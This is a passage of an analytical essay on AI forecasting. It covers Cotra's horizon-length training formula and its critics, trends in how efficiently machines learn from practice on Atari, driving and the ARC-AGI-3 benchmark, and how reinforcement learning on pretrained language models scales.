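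*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds that theory weakly supports the proportional rule and that the measurements are inconclusive. Its author doubts that forecasters can use the rule in practice. They would have to either measure a task's horizon through careful scaling experiments, which even leading laboratories have got wrong, or estimate it by reasoning about which feedback matters. For example, someone learning to run a company gets a lot of feedback long before the company succeeds or fails.

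The exponent α is also uncertain. Careful measurements for language models suggest that data should grow in proportion to network size, which would make α equal to 1 instead of 0.8. If K stayed the same, that change would multiply the compute for a transformative model by about 800, nearly as much as moving from the short range to the medium one. A new fit would probably also change K, so the true effect may be much smaller.

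### Do transformative tasks have to be long?

Cotra thought that a single model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person to transform the economy. Its training could not cover everything in advance, because it would have to pick up unfamiliar jobs or do research that nobody had done before. *Stochastic gradient descent*, the standard method for adjusting a network's parameters, needs far more examples than people do. Researchers had used it for decades without dramatically improving it, and she thought they were unlikely to design a replacement as efficient as human learning soon.

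They could instead use *meta-learning*, in which the slow method trains a model to be a fast learner. But comparing how well two models learn a job requires letting both of them learn it. Evolution involved a similar delay, because animal generations lasted months or years, and Cotra takes the length of a generation as a natural first guess for the horizon.

She tests the idea on a smaller problem, a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumes an hour of play per piece of feedback, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 billion parameters, which puts the network between a bee's brain and a mouse's. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at optimistic 2020 prices. She thinks this explains why nobody had built such a model. The absence of one is consistent with her formula but doesn't confirm it, since meta-learning might also have failed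 because the method was wrong.

Other tasks are short. Customer service calls last a few minutes, and a programmer can quickly check whether code runs. Cotra thought it likely that models with short horizons could take over more than 5% of paid human work, or make it much more efficient. She also noted that some highly skilled jobs consist of separate episodes. For example, an investor who assesses a new company every few days may need long experience to get good at it, but each assessment is a fairly separate task.

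AI might therefore have a transformative effect by doing many short tasks while people handle the rest. This weakens the premise considerably, but the premise fails altogether only if speeding up those tasks is enough to make the whole economy grow ten times faster. The slow parts that remain could easily hold growth back.

### Learning long tasks from short ones

Even if transformative tasks are long, most of the training for them might have a short horizon. Cotra gives the example of a simulated body that must learn to walk and is rewarded only if it goes left for 10,000 steps. Walking is complicated to learn, but feedback about falling over is almost immediate. The choice between left and right has a very long horizon but is simple to learn. If walking takes a million samples with a horizon of one step, and choosing a direction takes ten samples with a horizon of 10,000 steps, the average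 horizon is only 1.1 steps.

Cotra reports that OpenAI Five, for example, learned Dota 2 with a horizon of about two minutes, a small part of a full game. Its excellent short-range fighting made up for fairly ordinary long-term strategy.

Views differ on what such a mixture would look like for transformative AI. One is that a model can learn nearly everything by predicting text or other data, and then needs only a little extra training for long tasks. Another is that some fixed share of training has to be on long tasks. If 1% of the training has a one-year horizon, the average horizon is at least three and a half days, however short the rest is.

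One compromise is to assume that each tenfold longer timescale needs fewer examples, because skills partly carry over. Cotra models this by giving a fraction *q* of the training to one-second tasks, the same fraction of what remains to ten-second tasks, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes when *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years when *q* is 0.2. Lowering *q* from 0.8 to 0.2 therefore multiplies the training required by about 150,000, and nobody has measured *q* for anything like a transformative task.

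AI Futures Project gives a reason to expect skills to carry over to longer projects. People can run a twenty-year project without having completed thousands of them because they have learned to plan, remember, organise and pick up new skills, which lets them treat a large project as a series of smaller ones. Once a system has these abilities, extending its projects from one year to a hundred thousand years might take fewer new skills than extending them from one second to one day. METR's time horizon could then rise quickly, but it measures what a trained model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns the experience needed to train it.

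### If brains learn by other rules

Steven Byrnes objects in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that the formula's K and α need not hold for a system that learns the way a brain does. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the brain's algorithm is very different from a neural network's and that somebody will eventually work it out. A system using that algorithm would presumably need about as much data as a person does.

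Byrnes considers it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that training such a system from scratch would cost less than $10 million. He also thinks developers could plausibly be training it at industrial scale within ten years of understanding the algorithm.

He also objects to the factor of about 1,000 that Cotra adds to the human-lifetime anchor to allow for the inefficiency of machines. Her estimate of the brain's computation is already in computer operations, so he thinks she counts part of that inefficiency twice. He expects the right factor to be below one, because running the brain's algorithm directly should take less compute than simulating its neurons, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator.

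The objection works if its assumptions hold, but Byrnes says he doesn't fully believe them, and Cotra had largely rejected them. Their real disagreement is over whether people will discover a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's or will have to produce one through training. Under the formula's K × P^α, a system would have to run an enormous number of companies before it was good at running them. A discovery would reduce that number, though each company's results would take just as long to arrive.

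### Capability as total compute

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, proposed a rival model in 2022 that has no horizon at all. In his model, the capability of a well-designed system simply tracks the total compute that went into its training:

> capability ∼ compute per step × number of training steps

He applies this to animals as well as machines, provided the system divides its compute sensibly, with enough capacity to store what it learns. For animals, he counts the brain's activity up to maturity as training. The table gives some of his estimates.

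| System | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, a program that plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human, to about age 30 | 10^25 |

By this estimate, a person's training takes about 60 times as much compute as OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, and about a millionth of the median for Cotra's short range. Cannell concluded that AGI had a 75% chance of arriving by 2032.

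The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo questioned Cannell about this in the discussion that followed. Cannell called horizon length ill-defined and arbitrary, and argued that Cotra's formula contradicts what AI has already done, because it implies that nobody should be close to matching primate vision. Kokotajlo replied that the horizon was not arbitrary and that he doubted current AI was as impressive as a raven. But he thought the point about vision was good and asked to see the calculation.

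Their own numbers allow a rough comparison. Cannell treats an owl monkey's visual system as about a thousandth of a human brain, and judges that CLIP, an image-recognition system from OpenAI, outperforms it. For a network of that relative size and a horizon of one second, Cotra's formula gives about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is thousands of times more than CLIP needed by Cannell's figures. Some of the gap arises because a visual system does more than recognise objects. The horizon is already at its minimum, so it can't explain the rest. If Cannell is right about vision, the formula's assumptions about network size and data are wrong.

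Cannell also argued that if horizon length were real, it would already appear in machine learning papers. Kokotajlo gave this no weight and asked for an argument about the concept itself. Cannell then suggested that horizon length might stand for rare rewards or for meta-learning. He expected neither to hold AI back, because brains and advanced networks learn mostly from constant prediction, and developers would use meta-learning only if it saved effort. A few months later, Hilton and his colleagues published their measurement of the horizon's effect on the digit task. This answers Cannell's objection that the effect was missing from papers, but not his argument that developers can avoid long horizons.

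Cannell's model also has weaknesses. Nobody has an objective way to rank VPT, a Minecraft program, against a cat, and after a critic objected, Cannell corrected an early claim that VPT played as well as expert humans. Another reader pointed out that PaLM, Google's language model, had used about a quarter of his compute total for a human and seemed far below human ability. Cannell answered that PaLM should be compared with the brain's language areas, and that human-level compute gives a system only a chance of becoming AGI, because the system also needs a suitable design, training environment and goal. This reply is reasonable, but it brings back part of the horizon problem, because a suitable training environment must give feedback often enough.

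### How Cotra changed her forecast

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) notes in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. She had come to take training on short horizons more seriously, lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and seen faster progress than she expected. But she also considered that regulation and the need for huge investments might slow progress.

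Cotra partly anticipated the change to the horizon in her 2020 report. She wrote that developers would need time to build tools for turning long problems into short ones, and that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely each year. Her original weights did not include this change over time. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a separate error, an underestimate of how fast effective compute would grow.

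A lower bar also allows a shorter horizon. If AI can transform the economy by doing work that breaks into short pieces with checkable results, developers may never need to train a model on year-long tasks. By the formula, training a network of the same size takes a million times less compute with the median short horizon than with the median long one.

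## How much practice people and machines need

Forecasters can also estimate the difficulty ratio from how long people take to learn. They measure how many times more practice a program needs than a person to learn a game, and assume that number is at least as high for real work. Then they multiply that number by the time people take to learn a job.

Suppose, for illustration, that people learn a game in 2 hours and a profession in 10,000, and that a program needs 40 times as much practice as a person at both. The program then needs 80 hours for the game and 400,000 for the profession, so the difficulty ratio in experience is 5,000. That is also how many times longer the profession takes people. In general:

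> D in experience = (human hours for the job ÷ human hours for the game) × (gap on the job ÷ gap on the game)

If the two gaps are equal, the last term is 1 and D depends only on human learning times. If the gap is 100 times larger on the job, D rises to 500,000. The method therefore relies on the assumption that whatever makes a task slower for people to learn makes it slower for machines by the same factor.

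In 2017 the assumption didn't look absurd for games. AlphaGo Zero's 285 years of Go were about 250 times the roughly 10,000 hours that a very dedicated player might put in, and the best Atari program of that year used about 40 times as much practice as a person. These rough estimates differ by a factor of six, which is small in a forecast that deals in orders of magnitude, but the Atari figure has since changed.

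### From 83 hours to two

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) looked at Rainbow, a DeepMind program that combined several improvements to the 2015 Atari system. On a scale where random play scores 0% and human testers score 100%, Rainbow's median score across games passed 100% after about 18 million frames, or 83 hours, of play per game.

The table takes the human testers' two hours of practice as the human figure, and all but its last row comes from Irpan.

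| Program | Frames per game to reach a human median | Hours of play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | More than 200 million, if ever | Over 926 | Over 460 |
| Distributional DQN (2017) | 70 million | 324 | 162 |
| Rainbow (2017) | 18 million | 83 | 42 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Under 400,000 | Under 2 | Under 1 |

The gap between people and machines depends on what counts as human practice. Irpan thought most people pick up an Atari game within a few minutes. If a person takes five minutes, Rainbow would need about 1,000 times as much practice.

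EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns by itself how a game works and uses that knowledge to search ahead. MuZero learned mainly from the score. EfficientZero also predicts what will happen next and compares the prediction with what does happen, so it learns from every frame, even when the score doesn't change. After two hours of play, its average score was about 190% of the human level.

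It needed less experience partly because it used more computation on each frame. Training on two hours of play took about seven hours on four graphics chips. So a difficulty ratio measured in experience can fall a lot while the ratio measured in compute falls much less, or even rises.

The comparison with Rainbow isn't quite fair, because Rainbow's median covers 57 games and EfficientZero's covers only 26. The smaller set leaves out *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do many things right before scoring.

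AI Impacts' 2016 survey had asked about a similar achievement, beating human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. The median researcher gave even odds of this within five years. If EfficientZero's score rose in a straight line, it would have reached about 30% of the testers' level after 20 minutes, which might be enough to beat a novice.

### A ratio with a short shelf life

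Florian Dorner measured the trend just before EfficientZero appeared. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines sample efficiency as one divided by the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score.

He read the numbers off published training curves and estimated how long sample efficiency took to double:

| Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|
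| Atari, median of 57 games | 10 to 18 months |
| Simulated bodies, with exact positions as input | 5 to 24 months |
| Simulated bodies, with only the screen image | 4 to 9 months |

At the rates seen on Atari games, the practice machines need falls tenfold every three to five years. From Rainbow to EfficientZero, it fell at least 45-fold in about four years, halving every nine months or less, though the two were tested on different sets of games.

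If a forecaster in 2017 had multiplied the 10,000 hours of practice a profession takes by Rainbow's gap of 42, the resulting estimate of 420,000 hours would have been over 40 times too high by 2021, assuming the improvement in game programs carried over to the profession. D would then have to fall by the same factor if Rainbow remained the reference, but it could stay the same if the reference were the newest game program, because the practice needed for both the game and the profession would have shrunk. A difficulty ratio therefore needs a date and a named program so that readers can tell whether it still applies.

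The trend is less regular than a doubling time suggests. Dorner found almost no progress in 2016, and some of the improvement in 2019 came from running what was essentially Rainbow with different settings. The method could therefore already learn from less experience, but few people had tried to make it do so.

Many researchers cared more about high scores than about using fewer samples. The most ambitious Atari projects went from training on 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, about 48 years of play. Dorner attributes roughly half of the progress in top scores to this extra experience.

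### Two hours of Atari in 2025 and 2026

If Dorner's trend had continued for five years after EfficientZero, programs would now reach the human median after between two and eleven minutes of play. Most recent papers can't show whether this happened, because they still limit play to two hours and compare scores.

Those scores don't suggest such a leap. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) describes a program that learns a model of each game and practises inside that model. After two hours, its mean score was 156.6% of the human level, but its median was only 71.3%. It beat several similar programs, including DreamerV3 (2023), which had a mean of 125% and a median of 49%. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports further gains over another line of programs with the same two-hour limit.

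Programs far outscore people in a few games, which raises the mean. The table shows DreamerV3's results in five games. The DreamerV3 scores come from *NASDAQ* (2026), and the random and human scores come from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DreamerV3 after two hours | Share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 82 | 683% |
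| Assault | 222 | 742 | 683 | 89% |
| Battle Zone | 2,360 | 37,188 | 20,300 | 52% |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,118 | 13% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. A program that starts with random moves almost never scores, so it has little to learn from. A person can guess the goal immediately from seeing the chicken and the road.

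With the same two hours of practice, one program overtakes people at Boxing and learns nothing at Freeway. If the gap between people and machines varies this much across games on the same console, there's little reason to assume it is the same for a game and a profession.

Harder games still take far more practice. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses 200 million frames of training per game on ten challenging games, the same amount per game that DeepMind used in 2015.

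### Do two hours of Atari say anything about real work?

EfficientZero surprised Daniel Kokotajlo because people he respected had expected machines to keep needing far more data than humans for decades. He discussed it with Steven Byrnes, one of the critics of Cotra's formula.

Byrnes concluded that data efficiency wasn't quite what he cared about, and admitted that this sounded like moving the goalposts. EfficientZero plans one small time step at a time, which he considered a kind of brute force. A person who decides to buy cucumbers plans millions of muscle movements as a single action, and can invent new such actions along the way. Byrnes doubted that step-by-step planning would scale to common sense about the real world.

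Kokotajlo replied that two hours of Atari is about 1,000 seven-second clips, so perhaps EfficientZero learned a game from 1,000 pieces of experience. If a task that matters also needs 1,000 pieces, but each takes 20,000 hours, twice as long as people spend on almost any skill, he calculated that the total is 20 million hours. That is seven orders of magnitude more than EfficientZero had.

He then estimated how much compute a developer could afford in 2030. EfficientZero had trained for about a day on $10,000 of hardware. Spending $10 billion on hardware adds six orders of magnitude of compute, running it for 100 days adds two, and cheaper chips might add two more. The total is ten orders of magnitude, which would leave three for a network 1,000 times larger.

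The weakest step is the figure of 1,000 pieces of feedback. By Cotra's formula, a network 1,000 times larger needs about 250 times as many pieces, which is more than Kokotajlo's budget allows. The calculation also covers only compute, not elapsed time. Each piece takes 20,000 hours, or more than two years, so collecting 1,000 of them one after another would take over 2,000 years. Collecting them all at once would take just over two years, but the system could then learn from the results only once, whereas EfficientZero kept improving throughout its two hours.

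Byrnes had a different objection. Suppose developers want a program that writes good research essays. They have plenty of finished essays, but no record of how the writers figured out what to say. A program trained on the essays might learn the conclusions without learning how to reach them. And if developers could score "figuring things out" well enough, he thought, they could train for that directly.

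Kokotajlo agreed that the essay example probably wouldn't work and suggested a chatbot instead. It would first learn from logs of human conversations, then talk to hundreds of thousands of people for several years, with their satisfaction ratings as the reward, so it would have both the experience and the score. His argument needs only one important task like this, while Byrnes was asking whether the method would produce general intelligence, so they could both be right. Byrnes's question is the relevant one for a difficulty ratio meant to cover real-world tasks in general.

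### Learning to drive

Driving is a real job that people and machines have both practised a great deal. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, contrast it with board games in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), their entry for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer. They point out that AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess in nine hours because moves take little compute and scoring is automatic.

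A self-driving car has neither advantage. Companies have to run fleets on real roads, which costs billions of dollars, and they need people to judge the driving because waiting for crashes would be too dangerous. They also use simulators, but a simulator is only as good as its model of how traffic behaves, which is much of what the car has to learn. By 2023 Waymo, Google's sister company, had been working on the problem for 14 years and, in their judgement, still hadn't matched human drivers.

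Sanders later wrote that self-driving systems were learning more slowly than teenagers, even with fleets driving millions of miles. If a teenager practises for 50 hours at 30 miles an hour, every million miles is nearly 700 times as much practice. On Atari, the gap had closed two years earlier. The driving comparison leaves out the sixteen years the teenager has spent learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. The companies also weren't using EfficientZero, and they were trying to handle rare dangers that a new driver may not handle well either. Even so, a forecaster who had assumed the same gap for driving as for Atari would have been badly wrong.

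Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assessed driving as it stood in 2023, and their verdict was mixed even then. One of them regularly rode in driverless taxis and found them worse than human drivers but marvellous compared with earlier driverless taxis. They wrote that they would not be surprised by commercial success within the decade.

### Many learners or many lessons

Their larger argument is that some learning has to happen in order. A cook who bakes 100 soufflés one at a time can improve the recipe after each. An AI with 100 ovens can bake them all at once, but they all use the same recipe, so it gets only one chance to improve it. People learn complex jobs as the cook does, over twenty or thirty years. Faster computers wouldn't shorten the baking, so a machine that learned as people do could need decades too. The pair gave a 40% chance that somebody would find a way round this by 2043, assuming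 the basic algorithms existed.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought this was much too pessimistic. Developers already train systems by running huge numbers of copies in parallel, and he considered it extremely likely that 10,000 copies would cut the waiting time at least tenfold. Extrapolating from existing algorithms, he guessed that a system would need something like 10,000 rounds of practice in sequence, with a massive number of copies practising in each. If each round took an hour, the practice would take a little over a year. He found it hard to think of a physical task that gives no useful feedback within an hour.

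He added that people learn to operate unfamiliar machinery in tens of hours, and that research on hardware and software involves much less waiting. AI systems could do such research at perhaps ten times human speed, so even without parallel copies they might fit twenty years of learning into two.

Sanders agreed with nearly all of this, though he still expected contact with the real world to be a bottleneck. He gave the example of a swimming instructor. He couldn't picture a system getting good at the job through massive parallel trial and error on children. But he thought it might first become excellent at AI research and later apply its general understanding to teaching swimming, without putting children at risk.

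Christiano's estimate depends heavily on how long each round takes. If a round lasts a week instead of an hour, 10,000 rounds take 192 years, no matter how many copies are running. His reply is strong for tasks with quick feedback but much weaker for the slow tasks that worried Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, such as learning whether a business strategy works. Better algorithms could reduce the number of rounds, and intermediate feedback could shorten each one.

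Driving is a fairly poor example of the soufflé problem. A thousand cars can collect 24,000 hours of experience in a day, and a driver finds out within seconds whether a turn went well. Driving is hard to learn because real roads are expensive to practice on and the situations that matter most are rare. Christiano thought progress was slow mainly because there were no algorithms that learn anything like people do. On that view, driving is evidence of a wide gap between how people and machines learned in 2023, but not that machines have to learn slowly.

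### A benchmark that counts moves

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released a test of how efficiently a system learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test's 135 small puzzle games, which are played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels that build on one another, and most people who solve a game need only a few minutes.

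Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It ranks the people who completed a level by how many actions they took and uses one near the middle as the baseline. A system's score for the level is:

> level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

| System's actions, compared with the human baseline | Score for the level |
|---|---|
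| The same | 100% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Five times as many | 4% |
| Ten times as many | 1% |

Later levels count for more, with the fifth weighted five times as heavily as the first. An unfinished level scores zero, and slightly beating the human baseline earns a small bonus that can offset lower scores on other levels. To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline.

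The best score in the foundation's table for the launch was 0.50%. Because of the limit of five times, any finished level earns at least 4%, so a score that low means that the system finished almost none of the levels. It doesn't mean that the system needed about 14 times as many actions as a person, even though 1/14 squared is about 0.5%.

Scores then rose within months. The table includes figures from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The AI company Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

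| Model | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The last column uses a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The harness in the last column also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's complaint that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided developers hadn't made them for this benchmark and everyone reports the settings and the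 cost.

The standard figures are better for comparing companies, but the higher figures are arguably fairer for comparing machines with people, since a person doesn't forget their train of thought after each move. With the OpenAI harness and the most reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average, according to R&D World. By this measure, its gap on unfamiliar games is below 1.

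The measure counts only actions in the game, so a system can think for any length of time between moves. Astra needed less experience than a person, but its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. A person paid $25 an hour who took 20 minutes per game would cost about $8 a game.

Companies may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on a private set of puzzle games described by The Decoder than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with training on this kind of puzzle but don't prove it, and they aren't direct evidence about Astra.

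The games also share most of the features that make Go convenient to learn, such as pausing until the player moves. Astra's result therefore can't show that its gap would be below 1 for a job where feedback takes months.

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 also isn't a successor to EfficientZero's, because the two count experience differently. EfficientZero started each Atari game from scratch, so its two hours of play were all the experience it had. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count the enormous amount of training Astra had before its first move, or the childhood experience of the people it was compared with.

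## How pretraining on human text changes the starting point

The 2018 estimates assumed that a system would learn real-world tasks the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go, starting from random behaviour. Today's leading systems first train on a large share of what people have written, then start attempting tasks for a reward. They still learn by trial and error, but some of their first attempts succeed. For some tasks, this cuts the number of attempts they need by many orders of magnitude.

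### Two stages of training

Developers train these systems in two main stages. The first is *pretraining*, in which a language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The right answer is the token that actually comes next, so nobody has to build an environment or score the model's work.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, which a program can compute by checking the result. For example, it can check whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known answer, or whether code passes its tests. Between the two stages, developers often train the model to imitate worked solutions.

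Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version of the second stage:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at the same problem, each with a long chain of reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The learning algorithm subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's own reward.
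4. It then adjusts the model to make the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Once in a hundred tries or once in a trillion

The table shows how much depends on the model's chance of success before this stage begins. Its last column assumes each attempt costs 10 cents, the low end of Ryan Greenblatt's guess for a long attempt at a hard programming task, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025).

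| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts include a success | Average attempts per success | Cost of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | over 99.99% | 2 | $0.20 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 100 | $10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 10^12 | 0.0000000016% | 10^12 | $100 billion |

If a model succeeds in 1 of every 100 attempts, about one in seven groups of attempts gives it something to learn from. Each success makes the next one more likely, so learning speeds up. If it succeeds in only 1 of every 10^12 attempts, a developer would spend about $100 billion to see one success, which would change the model only slightly.

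Suppose a task has twelve steps, all of which have to be right, and a learner has a 10% chance at each. It succeeds once in 10^12 attempts. If pretraining raises the chance at each step to 68%, the learner succeeds about once in 100 attempts, which is ten orders of magnitude fewer attempts per success on the same task.

AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem, even though it started from random moves, because every game of self-play has a winner. On most real tasks, every attempt could fail. A developer can sometimes reward partial progress or start with easier versions of the task, but somebody has to design those rewards or easier versions.

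Small experiments show a similar divide. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for producing one particular quotation, and models that initially gave it too little probability never learned it. They also tried one problem from AIME, a maths competition for US high-school students. A model first trained on the correct derivation soon solved the problem about 85% of the time, while the same model without this training stalled near 10%. The stall is a little puzzling, since a model that succeeds once in ten tries should have plenty to learn from. The experiments are also narrow, since they cover only one quotation and one problem.

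*CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a training method based on the same idea. The method treats every problem as unsolvable at first and trains the model to imitate worked solutions. It switches to reinforcement learning once the model can solve a problem often enough. The worked solutions prepare the model for reinforcement learning on problems that pretraining didn't cover well enough.

### New abilities or better odds?

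How much pretraining reduces the difficulty ratio depends partly on whether RL can add abilities that the pretrained model lacks. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that RL mostly makes a model more likely to do things it could already do. A model usually does better after RL when it gets only a few attempts at each problem, but the pretrained model often catches up when both get many attempts.

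Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that RL can either reduce or increase the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts. They tested two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, before and after RL training on 48,000 maths problems. Most often, a model solved more test problems on its first attempt after RL but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. On a task called BoxNet, however, where the pretrained model rarely succeeded, the larger model's first-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

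The researchers also compared the reasoning in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different approaches to a question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. About 13% of the answers after RL used an approach that hadn't appeared in the earlier ones. These approaches may not have been new to the model, because an approach it uses 1% of the time will be missing from 16 answers about 85% of the time.

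The strongest claim on the other side concerns ProRL, a longer training run that, according to Khatri and colleagues, uncovered strategies beyond the original model's abilities. But Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning, RL could widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common. It is therefore hard to tell from scores alone whether RL produced new strategies or made rare existing ones more common.

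How much compute RL takes depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *Primitives and Paths* cites experiments in which changing the pretraining text changed the behaviours that RL later strengthened. Two companies could face different difficulty ratios for the same job because they pretrained on different text.

### How far extra training goes

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of computing on single AI chips to measure how success rises with RL compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

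> R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the success rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, and B is 1. It reaches 40% at C_mid, 56% with ten times as much compute, and 59.6% with a hundred times as much. It never reaches 70%. Anyone who uses a difficulty ratio assumes that enough training will reach the target. But on a curve like this, the ratio can be infinite for one training method and modest for another.

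In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model also beat a smaller one while using only a sixth of the RL compute, so a developer can use less compute for RL by using more for pretraining. Methods that looked better in short runs sometimes had lower ceilings, so it is risky to extrapolate from small experiments without fitting the whole curve.

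A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the longest run closely predicted the result at 100,000. This is impressive for such erratic training, but compute only doubled, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues also extended their runs to nearly twice the compute used for fitting. Their predictions held up well in maths but less well in coding and planning. In the run that trained only on maths, performance kept rising by about the same amount each time compute was multiplied by a given factor, while in a run that added coding problems it began to level off.

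Zheng and colleagues tested their predictions with a hundred times more compute, but in video games and with agents trained from scratch. Forecasts of general AI need to extrapolate much further than that.

### Ten thousand times more training

A language model can also do better by thinking for longer, which means writing more tokens before it answers. The compute used for this is called *inference compute*. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL training compute has to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

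His evidence comes mainly from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, and its successor o3. The charts show the models' scores on versions of AIME.

| What increased | By how much | Score | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1's inference compute | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| o1's RL compute | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |
| RL compute, from early o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 points |

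Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 15 percentage points, so going from 20% to 80% takes a 10,000-fold increase. The same gain takes a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

Ord also compares whole models. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and matched its scores with roughly a third as many tokens. He says the similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 would be consistent with another tenfold increase in RL.

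Companies could accept such poor returns because they started with very little RL. In Ord's example, raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by less than 10%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that RL compute had matched pretraining compute for Grok 4 in July 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier reasoning model, had used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues.

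Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute would have the same effect. Ord doubles the orders of magnitude for RL, which gives a million times more compute. In November 2025, he expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before scaling RL stopped being cheap.

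#### Is the exchange rate right?

Some of the criticism concerns the charts. OpenAI's original o1 charts had no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's paper reproduces a later version with relative numbers, which confirms that both charts cover a hundredfold increase, but OpenAI has not disclosed the absolute amounts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) still describes the data as thin, because Ord estimates the slopes from a few points and outsiders don't know the details of the training. The comparisons between models are weaker still, because o3 and GPT-5 may have differed from their predecessors in much more than RL, and OpenAI has not confirmed the tenfold increase for GPT-5.

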